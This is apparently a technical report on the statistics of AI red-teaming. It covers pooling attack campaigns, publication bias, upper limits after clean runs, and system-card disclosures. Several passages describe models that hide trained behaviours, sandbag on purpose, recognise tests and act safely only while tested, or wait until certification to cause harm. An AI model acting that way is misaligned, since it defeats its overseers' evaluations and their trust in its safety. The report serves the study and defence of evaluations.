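*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a partial correction for adaptive bias. The method takes short stretches of a campaign, during which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffles the results within each one. It then estimates the discovery rate for each stretch as if the fuzzer were not adapting, and fits a trend through the estimates. For four of five programs, this predicted future discovery rates with at most a tenth of the error of the standard method. The correction requires a long campaign whose discovery rate falls smoothly, and a few hundred attempts by human testers may not show such a trend.

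In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to measure adaptive bias directly by running the same fuzzer with and without feedback. A red team could copy this design by showing the results of earlier attempts to only some of its testers.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to AI in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They use bets like those behind e-values to put an upper limit on the chance that the next task in real use will produce a new kind of failure. The developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. The basic method draws test tasks at random from the distribution expected in real use, and an extension allows a different distribution if the shift is known. The method is therefore much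 better suited to testing a coding assistant with logs of past requests than to testing against deliberate attackers, who change their requests in response to the system's defences and whose distribution nobody knows in advance.

### Combining worst-case results

Some claims are about the strongest attack rather than an average. The worst case is the highest success rate among all the attacks a claim covers, so it is at least as high as the rate of any one of them. Suppose one team's best attack succeeds 40% of the time and another team's best attack succeeds 5% of the time, on the same system and goals. If the claim covers both attacks, taking the larger rate shows that the worst case is at least 40%. The average, 22.5%, would understate it, because an attacker who had both attacks would use the stronger one.

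Averaging would also make a system look safer when testing is weak. A third team whose best attack never works would lower the average to 15%, although the system would be no safer. As in the audits of Zhou and colleagues, testing can disprove robustness by finding a failure mode, but it can't prove robustness.

The claim must specify which attacks count. With unlimited attempts, any attack with a constant chance of success will eventually work, so a worst case needs a limit on the attacker's attempts, knowledge and access. GPT-5.6's outside testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning. An attack that depended on doing so would not count towards a worst case for members of the public.

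Luck often inflates the highest observed success rate. If a team tries 20 attacks 50 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%, the highest observed rate will average about 18.5%. As with attack styles, rerunning the top attack and using only the new attempts removes this bias.

Campaign E can't be included in any average, but it can contribute fully to an estimate of the worst case. If its organisers share the five successful attacks, an analyst can run each one 100 more times and compute a 99% lower confidence limit for its success rate. The chance that any of the five limits is too high is then at most 5%. If one attack succeeds 40 times out of 100, its lower limit is about 29%, so the worst-case success rate would be at least that high, even though the pooled rate for campaigns A to D is 1.06%. D's 300 failures with other attacks would not reduce this limit.

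## Results reported only when an attack succeeds

Some teams publish a full count of attempts, but only if an attack succeeded. A reader who finds three such reports can't tell whether three teams attacked the model or thirty. The likelihood principle often lets an analyst ignore why a campaign stopped, but it doesn't let a reader ignore why the team published. The principle applies to the data the analyst has, and a reader who sees only published campaigns has different data from the team.

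Dawid and Dickey (1977), in *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data*, treat the decision to report as part of the data. When a team publishes a campaign's two successes, the reader observes both the successes and the decision to publish them. The likelihood is the probability of both, so it must include the reporting rule.

The statistician Thomas Lumley's blog post *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* gives an example with two scientists. Alice measures many effects. She publishes a likelihood ratio when the evidence for an effect is strong, and otherwise reports only that there wasn't enough evidence. Bob can't see her measurements. If he uses the ratios she publishes and ignores her other reports, he will end up believing that every effect is real. To avoid this, he needs to know how often Alice finds strong evidence when an effect is present and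 when it is absent. These are the error rates of a frequentist test. Alice can ignore them because she has all the data.

### Dividing by the chance of publication

Suppose a team makes n attempts and publishes only if at least one succeeds. All n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the team publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Among published campaigns, the probability of exactly k successes is the binomial probability divided by the chance of publication:

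C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) / [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The divisor contains p, so it doesn't cancel as an ignorable stopping factor does. For k of 2 or more, the likelihood peaks at the value of p that satisfies

n × p / [1 − (1 − p)^n] = k

The left side is the average number of successes in a published campaign. For 2 successes in 100 attempts, the solution is about 1.6%, compared with an observed rate of 2%. At a true rate of 1.6%, campaigns average 1.6 successes, but only 80% of them have any, and those campaigns average 2. The correction shrinks quickly as successes increase. For 5 successes in 100 attempts, it lowers the estimate only from 5% to 4.97%, because at that rate 100 attempts would rarely all fail.

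For 1 success in 100, the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero, even though a model with a rate of exactly zero would have given the team nothing to publish. A published campaign must have at least one success. At any rate above zero, some have two or more, so the average number of successes per published campaign is above 1, and it approaches 1 as the rate falls. The likelihood of observing exactly one success therefore keeps rising as the rate falls toward zero.

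The result still limits how high the rate can be. If the rate were 4.4%, only 5% of published campaigns would have a single success, so the 95% upper limit is 4.4%, barely below the uncorrected 4.7%. A rate of 1% also remains plausible, with a likelihood 58% as high as the value it approaches as the rate nears zero. The result no longer provides evidence against very low rates, because a published campaign of 100 attempts would be expected to show one success whether the rate were 0.1% or 0.001%.

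The correction also makes the stopping rule matter again. Campaign C's team was going to continue until it succeeded, so it was bound to have a result to publish, whatever the success rate. The divisor is therefore 1, and the estimate stays at 2.5%. If a team with a fixed budget of 40 attempts had one success and would have published nothing without a success, its corrected estimate would be zero. With complete reporting, the two records would have proportional likelihoods.

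### When the missing campaigns are known

Suppose ten teams each publish a campaign of 100 attempts on the same model. Eight teams had one success and two had two, so the raw rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. If all teams publish only when they succeed, the estimate corrected for this is 0.38%. At that rate, about 32% of campaigns would have any success, so around 22 others probably ran and found nothing.

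Now suppose that a public register lists exactly 22 more campaigns of 100 attempts, none with published results. Each must have had 100 failures. Adding them gives 12 successes in 3,200 attempts. The rate is again 0.38%, but the standard error falls from about 0.26 percentage points to 0.11. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, use the term *censoring* when there is a register and *truncation* when readers don't know which studies are missing. They point out that the truncated likelihood is still valid under censoring but leaves out some of the information.

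Two people can therefore read the same report and correctly reach different estimates. Suppose a campaign of 100 attempts reports two successes. The developer who commissioned it would have understood silence to mean 100 failures, and should estimate a success rate of 2%. An outsider who would not have heard of the campaign if every attempt had failed should estimate 1.6%.

### Choosing the best result from a complete log

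Even a team that reports every result makes a selection if it tries 20 styles of attack and draws attention to the best one. Frequentists adjust for this selection, but Bayesians don't, because a posterior already takes account of all the data. The posterior for a style is the same whether someone chose that style in advance or because it came top. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and it is known as *Dawid's selection paradox*.

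Suppose an analyst believes that success rates vary across attack styles according to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has an average of 10%. The best of 20 styles succeeds 9 times in 50, or 18%. The posterior average for that style is (1 + 9)/(10 + 50), or 16.7%, the same as if the team had tried no other style. But if every style had a true rate of 10%, as in the last section's example, the best of 20 would have an observed success rate of about 18% through luck alone.

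Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, shows by simulation that the Bayesian answer is right if the prior is right. Each run simulated ten drugs, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and measured with an error variance of 4. Senn picked a drug at random in half the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. The line that best predicted the true effect from the measured one had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the drugs with the highest measurements. A measurement of 5 therefore indicated a true effect of about 1 in both cases.

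*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that a fully specified prior contains a great deal of information. Knowing the exact distribution of true effects is equivalent to having already measured thousands of drugs very precisely, so data on the other nine drugs in the experiment add nothing. Nobody knows that much about how attack styles perform against a new model.

Senn's remedy is a *hierarchical* prior, in which the drugs belong to a class whose average effect is unknown, so the other drugs provide evidence about the class. In one example with five drugs, the best measures 3 and the rest average 1, and the simple prior gives an estimate of 2 for the best. With the hierarchical prior, that estimate falls to about 1.3 if all drugs in a class have the same true effect. If most of the variation is within classes, the estimate is slightly above 2. Senn finds this dependence on the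 prior disturbing, because how much classes differ can't be estimated from a single experiment on one class. A red team with 20 styles can at least estimate how much the styles differ. If the other 19 all have rates close to 10%, a hierarchical model will pull the winning style's 18% most of the way back to 10%.

The paradox does not justify hiding the other results. Senn also describes a case in which a researcher measures *one* treatment 200 times, splits the results into ten samples of 20 and reports the highest average. Here a Bayesian must adjust under any prior, because all ten samples are evidence about the same quantity. If a red team did this with an attack that works 5% of the time, its best batch of 20 would show a success rate of about 13% on average.

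Dawid, commenting on Senn's article, warned that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, the answer can become far more sensitive to the prior. A prior chosen for convenience may then give results that nobody should believe.

### Estimating the reporting rule

Dividing by 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that teams always publish successes and never publish null results. Real reporting is less strict. Andrews and Kasy give the general form. If g(k) is the chance that a study with result k gets published, the likelihood for a published study is

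g(k) × P(k) / (average of g over all the results the study could have had)

where P(k) is the ordinary probability of the result. Only the divisor depends on the unknown rate. The estimate can be very sensitive to g. For 1 success in 100 attempts, it is 1% if null results are as likely to appear as successes, 0.5% if they are a sixth as likely, and zero if they never appear.

Andrews and Kasy describe two ways to estimate g from published studies. One uses replications, in which researchers repeat each study with the same protocol on a new sample. Without selective publication, an original and its replication are interchangeable, so a success followed by a failure should be as common as the reverse. Suppose independent testers repeat a set of published red-team campaigns, and 12 go from success to failure while only 2 go from failure to success. Null results would then be about a sixth as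 likely to be published as successes. Andrews and Kasy found that statistically significant results in experimental economics and psychology were 10 to 50 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

The other method needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision. Without selection, the imprecise studies' results should look like a noisier version of the precise studies' results. Applied to research on the minimum wage, the method suggests that studies that found a significant loss of jobs were four times as likely to enter a large meta-study as those that found a significant gain.

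Red-team results may not meet the requirements of either method. Replication requires the original prompts and the original model, but teams often keep prompts confidential, and developers patch or retire models. The second method requires the number of attempts to be unrelated to the true rate. This condition fails if teams stop when they succeed, because weak models then get short campaigns, or if developers pay for more testing of models that worry them. The method also assumes that estimates are approximately normally distributed, which doesn't hold for campaigns with three or fewer successes.

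Both methods also assume that the chance of publication depends only on the result, apart from recorded features such as the topic. But a red team may also withhold a finding because it's too dangerous, a contract forbids publication or the developer hasn't fixed it yet. With only a few published campaigns per model, an analyst can realistically do little more than try several values of g and report how much the answer changes.

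### Findings without a count of attempts

None of these corrections works for campaign E, because they all need n. E's five successes prove that attacks can succeed against the model, and D's 300 failures can't contradict that. But the five successes give almost no information about how often attacks succeed. Any rate above zero would produce five successes on average for some number of attempts, so the likelihood favours no rate until the analyst has some information about the number of attempts.

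A rough upper limit on the number of attempts is enough to set a rough lower limit on the success rate. If 50 people took part and each could have made at most 2,000 attempts before the deadline, there were at most 100,000 attempts. Assuming the attempts were independent, the 95% lower limit on the success rate per attempt is 0.002%. The developer can usually provide a much more accurate count, because the company that hosts the model can count the conversations that came from the bounty's accounts. If the developer published that count, an analyst could use E alongside the other campaigns, even if every prompt stayed secret.

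Lists of findings can help with a different question, which is how many distinct flaws the model has. Suppose one team lists 12 flaws and another lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different flaws, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method with tagged fish, as in Roberts's lake. The estimate is imprecise because the lists overlap so little. With 3 shared flaws the estimated total would have been 40, and with 5 it would have been 24.

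It also assumes that a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, which is false when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 5 easy flaws, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, of which the first team finds 10% and the second 7.5%. On average the lists will have 12 and 10 flaws, with 3.8 in common. These averages imply a total of about 32 flaws, but the model has 85. Most of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so it is a poor guide to the number of hard ones.

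Shared methods also make the estimated total too low, because two teams that start from the same public collection of jailbreaks, or run the same automated attacker, will find many of the same flaws and miss the same others.

Other practices make the estimate too high. If the developer fixes the first team's 12 flaws before the second team starts, or a bounty pays only for flaws that nobody has reported, the lists may not overlap at all, and the formula divides by zero. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. In the Gray Swan competition, one template succeeded across 21 scenarios, which an analyst could count as one flaw or as 21. Even a reliable estimate of the total number of flaws wouldn't give a success rate, because a model with 30 flaws may be harder to break than a model with one obvious flaw.

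### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers describe a model's safety testing in its system card. In 2026, the most usable red-team figures in these documents came from benchmarks with fixed attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both the size of one such test, 1,810 curated prompt injections from Gray Swan's arena, and the number of attempts. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic broke down its rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by product type, number of attempts and safeguards. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

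Reports give much less detail about open-ended searches. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated search for jailbreaks against Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the responses of the model under attack. Readers can't convert this figure into a number of attempts without knowing how much computing time each one took. The search found additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it implemented mitigations for these jailbreaks but doesn't say how many it found.

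Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not state how many attempts they made or why they stopped. The criteria also act as a reporting rule. OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, then how far it degraded the model's abilities, so the teams may have found lesser jailbreaks that don't appear in the result. In the same card, OpenAI does publish exact counts for tests of Astra's hacking ability, such as 86 of 226 challenges solved in an evaluation by the security company Irregular.

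A percentage reported without the number of attempts doesn't show how precise the estimate is. In an article about its preparations for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor. A rate of 91.5% could be 183 refusals in 200 requests, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 1,830 in 2,000, with a margin of about 1 point.

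Rounding causes a similar problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with harmful chat requests at a rate of 0.00 without an attack and 0.01 or 0.02 with a user jailbreak, depending on the version. A rate of 0.00 could mean no violations in 50 requests or four in 1,000, and the difference matters to anyone pooling results on rare failures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports automated safety evaluations as percentage changes from another model. Without a baseline, readers can see which model did better but can't work out either model's rate. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes breaking the models' cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An analyst can't put that description into a likelihood, though it may fairly reflect what the testers experienced.

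### A reporting template

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated within a group of related prompts. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and some of the 2026 cards, which it does not cover, give more detail.

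Kaur proposes a 22-field template for developers to complete for each category of harm before citing a null result as evidence of safety. The basic fields are the unit of a trial (a prompt or a whole campaign), the exact number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes counted in the same unit, and the number of responses per prompt. Reporting these four would have prevented the confusion over Claude 2's 328 prompts and 1,640 responses. Other fields cover the correlation between trials, an upper confidence limit, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and the strongest claim the result supports.

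Developers already hold the counts that Kaur's template requires. Kaur says they hold the rest of the required data too, but that is not obvious for two fields: the chance that the procedure would break an unsafe model, and the chance that it would break an acceptable one. Kaur notes that developers routinely build the reference models needed to measure the first, but almost never report how often a test succeeds against them. Kaur concedes that the second is even harder to estimate, and would accept an upper bound.

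The template is for weighing one null result, so it has no fields for the stopping rule or the reporting rule, which an analyst needs to combine campaigns. Kaur separately recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria in advance. Registration would also reveal that a campaign existed if its results never appeared. Teams that don't register could still add two sentences to their reports saying why testing stopped and whether they would have published if every attack had failed.

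## What campaigns that find nothing add up to

A campaign that finds nothing limits how high the attack success rate could be, but it doesn't show that attacks on the model never work. If one attempt in 500 succeeded, a team would still see 300 straight failures, as Campaign D did, 55% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't imply that the risks are low.

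If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is approximately

3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For D it gives a limit of 1%, and the exact limit is 0.99%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming series of operations without complications. Drug companies use it for side effects that no trial participant had, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. After a null result, the limit depends only on the number of attempts, so 30 failed attempts give a limit of about 10% even for a very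 robust model.

Analysts can combine null results for the same success rate by adding the attempts. If a second team, like D, made 300 independent attempts at the same kinds of goals without success, the upper limit for both together would be 3/600, or 0.5%. If D had tried only malware and the second team only weapons, the limit for each category would stay at 1%. The 0.5% limit would apply only to the average of the two rates, because one could be close to 1% if the other were close to zero. An analyst also can't use D's result alone just because D found nothing. The 7 successes in 660 attempts across campaigns A to D are consistent with a rate of up to about 2%.

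Correlation between attempts weakens the limit considerably. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers assessors who can't rule out dependence between tests that would make an unreliable program likely to pass them all. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.01 between D's attempts raises the limit on the average rate across such campaigns from 1% to about 2.2%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 9%.

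For Bayesians, the prior matters more than usual, because there are no successes to outweigh it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note that a flat prior gives a limit of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Jeffreys' prior would lower D's limit to 0.64%. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge instead. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical scans, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that rate lowers the limit to 0.11%. A red team could use the previous model's success rate in the same way if it had good reason to think the two models were similar.

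Winkler and colleagues also warn that using an upper limit in later calculations isn't always cautious. Suppose a judge made no mistakes on 300 attacks known to have failed, so the upper limit on its false positive rate is 1%. Assuming a rate of 1% makes any apparent success look more like a judging error, and so makes the model look safer.

### How far a clean benchmark can move the odds

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The comparison is between a model with an elevated harm rate, p_high, and an acceptable model with half that rate, p_low. If none of n independent prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is

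[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, D's 300 attempts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 4.5. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86 and the odds hardly change, because a model with either rate would probably produce no failures in 300 attempts.

The number of clean prompts needed therefore rises as the harm becomes rarer:

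| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them by a factor of 10 | To cut them by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Comparing the elevated rate with zero, instead of with half that rate, would only halve these numbers. How far the odds must fall depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100 before approving release.

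If a campaign ran all 520 AdvBench prompts and found no harm, the odds that the model has a harm rate of 1% would fall by at least a factor of 10. The odds of a 0.01% harm rate would fall by less than 3%. The same result would put an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, which is 57 times as high as 0.01%.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given budget. For a benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean run of the largest size the budget allows, and rescoring the same responses later cannot add to that evidence. If the budget allows at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only if the elevated harm rate is above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

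A judge that also counts borderline responses can raise a category's rate above this boundary, because borderline responses are more common. A campaign that finds nothing is then evidence that borderline responses are rare, but the developer still has to show that serious harm becomes rarer when borderline responses do.

Kaur also finds that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful response whenever the elevated rate is above 0.13%. But the clean run outweighs contrary evidence only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%, because above 0.27% a run with one harmful response also favours the acceptable model. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, the riskier model would produce about five harmful responses on average, so seeing only one is evidence for the acceptable model.

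All these harm rates are assumptions, some based on published estimates. The benchmark sizes are real, but Kaur did not measure how often any model fails on them.

### Extending the calculation to campaigns

The same formula applies to adaptive red teams if each trial is a whole campaign instead of a single attempt. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q0 the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. After n independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

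[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

In the earlier single-trial example, q1 was 0.9 and q0 was 0.1, so one clean campaign cut the odds of an unsafe model by a factor of 9. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit is a factor of 2, so this is log2(9), or 3.17 bits. A benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five clean campaigns together give only 2.92 bits, a factor of 7.6. If q1 and q0 are equal, a clean campaign gives no evidence, however often the team succeeds elsewhere.

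A high q0 doesn't always make a clean result weak evidence, because the formula compares how often campaigns find nothing on safe and unsafe models. If a team breaks 99% of unsafe models (q1) and 90% of safe ones (q0), one clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 10 (0.10/0.01). If q1 were 95%, the factor would be only 2, so small errors in a high q1 matter a lot. Kaur chose these values of q1 and q0 as illustrations, and they don't describe any real red team.

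### Measuring success against a known unsafe model

Estimating q1 on a *positive control*, a reference model known to be unsafe, takes many campaigns. If all 20 of 20 campaigns succeed, the team's miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. Showing that q1 is at least 99% would take about 300 successes in a row.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 positive controls for the related task of finding behaviours that a model hides. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Even if the agent never reported a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, a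 single audit that found nothing would divide the odds of a hidden behaviour by only 1.6 with ordinary chat or 2.4 with the best tool.

The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the controls. Across tools, the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future models will resemble, so they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of control.

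Estimating q0 also requires safe models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. In this first phase, it missed one and wrongly accused all three normal models. Taken at face value, a clean verdict from this team would count *against* a model. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

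Developers could often use an earlier model as a rough positive control. Four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, while a similar exercise had produced findings against GPT-5.6. The earlier findings show that such teams can succeed, but one exercise isn't enough to tell whether they succeed 50% or 95% of the time.

### Targets that recognise a test

A positive control is misleading if the real target behaves differently under test. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 30% of campaigns as tests and behaves like a safe model in those campaigns. With the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.1, q1 falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 2.6 instead of 9.

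Many models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

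*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which an attacker with access to a system's inputs does nothing until an evaluator certifies the system, then begins to interfere. Every test result is as probable as it would be without the attacker, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long testing lasts. Suppose certification allows 1,000 unmonitored tasks, clean systems pass 95% of the time, and interference raises the rate of harmful events from 1% to 10%. The attacker can then cause an average of 1,000 × 0.09 × 0.95, or about 86, additional harmful events.

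A stricter test doesn't reduce this number if clean systems still pass as often, but monitoring after certification can. In one of Singh's experiments, monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the system also carried out fewer tasks when its certification was revoked.

### When similar teams all fail

If two independent campaigns each have q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, two clean results cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 81. But an average q1 of 0.9 could mean that campaigns always break 80% of unsafe models and break the other 20% only half the time. In that case, 5% of unsafe models would get past both campaigns (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), instead of the 1% expected under independence, and the factor would be about 16. This can happen even if the teams never met or shared tools, because the same models are hard for both.

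Software engineers discovered decades ago that separately written programs don't fail independently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that programs written by AI agents don't fail independently either. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining five AI-written programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

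*AuditBench* shows a similar pattern. If every run had the average success rate of 35.5%, 16 independent runs would all miss a hidden behaviour about 0.1% of the time. But on one group of models, the agent using ordinary chat detected opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, 16 runs would all miss it 36% of the time.

Shared tools add another source of joint failure. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, g is the chance of a blind spot that defeats every team, and q is each team's chance of missing the problem otherwise. All k teams miss it with probability

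g + (1 − g) × q^k

If there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot hides an unsafe model's failures from every team, the chance that they all find nothing never falls below 5%, however many teams are added. Their clean results therefore can't cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of 20. An unsafe model can cause such a blind spot by recognising tests and behaving safely during them. If it has a 30% chance of recognising every campaign and otherwise recognises none, the limit is a factor of 3.3.

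A team with different methods can therefore be worth more than any number of similar ones. If two unrelated teams each miss 10% of unsafe models, only 1% get past both, provided that the same models aren't hard for both. The value of g is usually a matter of judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses likelihood ratios but gives no figures for them in its main text, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped and the probabilities were highly subjective. An analyst with several clean campaigns can at least calculate the combined factor for a range of values of g and report the smallest result alongside the product.

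## Building one analysis from differently designed campaigns

An analyst can use all five campaigns of the running example in a single analysis, despite their different designs, by taking the decisions in this order:

1. Choose the estimand. For A to D it could be the chance that one attempt succeeds against this version of the model, with goals and attackers like theirs. Chouldechova and colleagues also put this step first in their recommendations.
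2. Align versions and judges. Split each log wherever the developer changed the model, and score all the saved responses with the same judge.
3. Write each campaign's likelihood under its own design.
4. Check whether a single rate could plausibly explain all the results.
5. Pool the campaigns if it could. If their rates probably differ, give each campaign its own. If the target systems differ, compare them. Findings that fit none of these go in a list.

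An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the results can choose which estimate to report. Pooling campaigns A to D gives 1.06%. Dropping D as an outlier gives 1.9%, and dropping B and C because they stopped on a success gives 0.6%.

The second step can change the results more than any of the later ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods with 50 harmful requests on each of three models. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Of its 150 cases, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 as successes, while a language model that also scored answers for being specific and convincing counted 4. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected responses merely translated the request back into English.

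An analyst should not pool campaigns scored by different judges. If both teams saved the model responses, the analyst can rescore them all with one judge. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability while answering the main research question.

### What each campaign contributes

Each kind of record has its own likelihood, and the likelihoods of independent campaigns multiply.

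| What the team published | Contribution to the likelihood | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Complete counts, k successes in n attempts (A to D) | p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) | Stopping was not informative |
| Whether each goal fell within K attempts | 1 − F(K) for each goal that fell, F(K) for each that didn't | How vulnerability varies between goals |
| Counts from a fixed budget, published only after a success | p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) / [1 − (1 − p)^n] | The team never publishes null results |
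| k successes, no count of attempts (E) | Average of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over possible values of n | How probable each n is |

In the second row, F(K) is the chance that K attempts at a randomly drawn goal all fail. If vulnerability varies according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, Feng and colleagues give a formula that is equivalent to

F(K) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + K − 1)/(α + β + K − 1)

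If success rates across goals follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9, the average success rate per attempt is 10%, and 47% of goals are still unmet after ten attempts. If every goal had a success rate of exactly 10%, only 35% would be. A single best-of-10 rate can't determine both α and β, so the analyst needs either the number of successes for each goal or an outside estimate of how much success rates vary between goals.

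When those numbers are available, Feng and colleagues' likelihood allows a different number of attempts at each goal. They advise against fitting a curve to success rates already calculated for each goal, because that treats a rate from five attempts as exact. In simulations with 159 goals, ten attempts per goal gave much better estimates of α and β than five, and estimates from 50 attempts were almost as good as those from 1,000.

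E can go into the formula in the last row, but it adds little information about the success rate. If the bounty hunters are equally likely to have made 500, 5,000 or 50,000 attempts, E's five successes have almost the same likelihood at rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Its findings are more useful in a list of known weaknesses.

### Checking for a common rate

A to C have 7 successes in 360 attempts, or 1.9%. If D had the same rate, the chance of 300 straight failures would be

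(1 − 7/360)^300 ≈ 0.3%

So a common rate for all four campaigns is doubtful.

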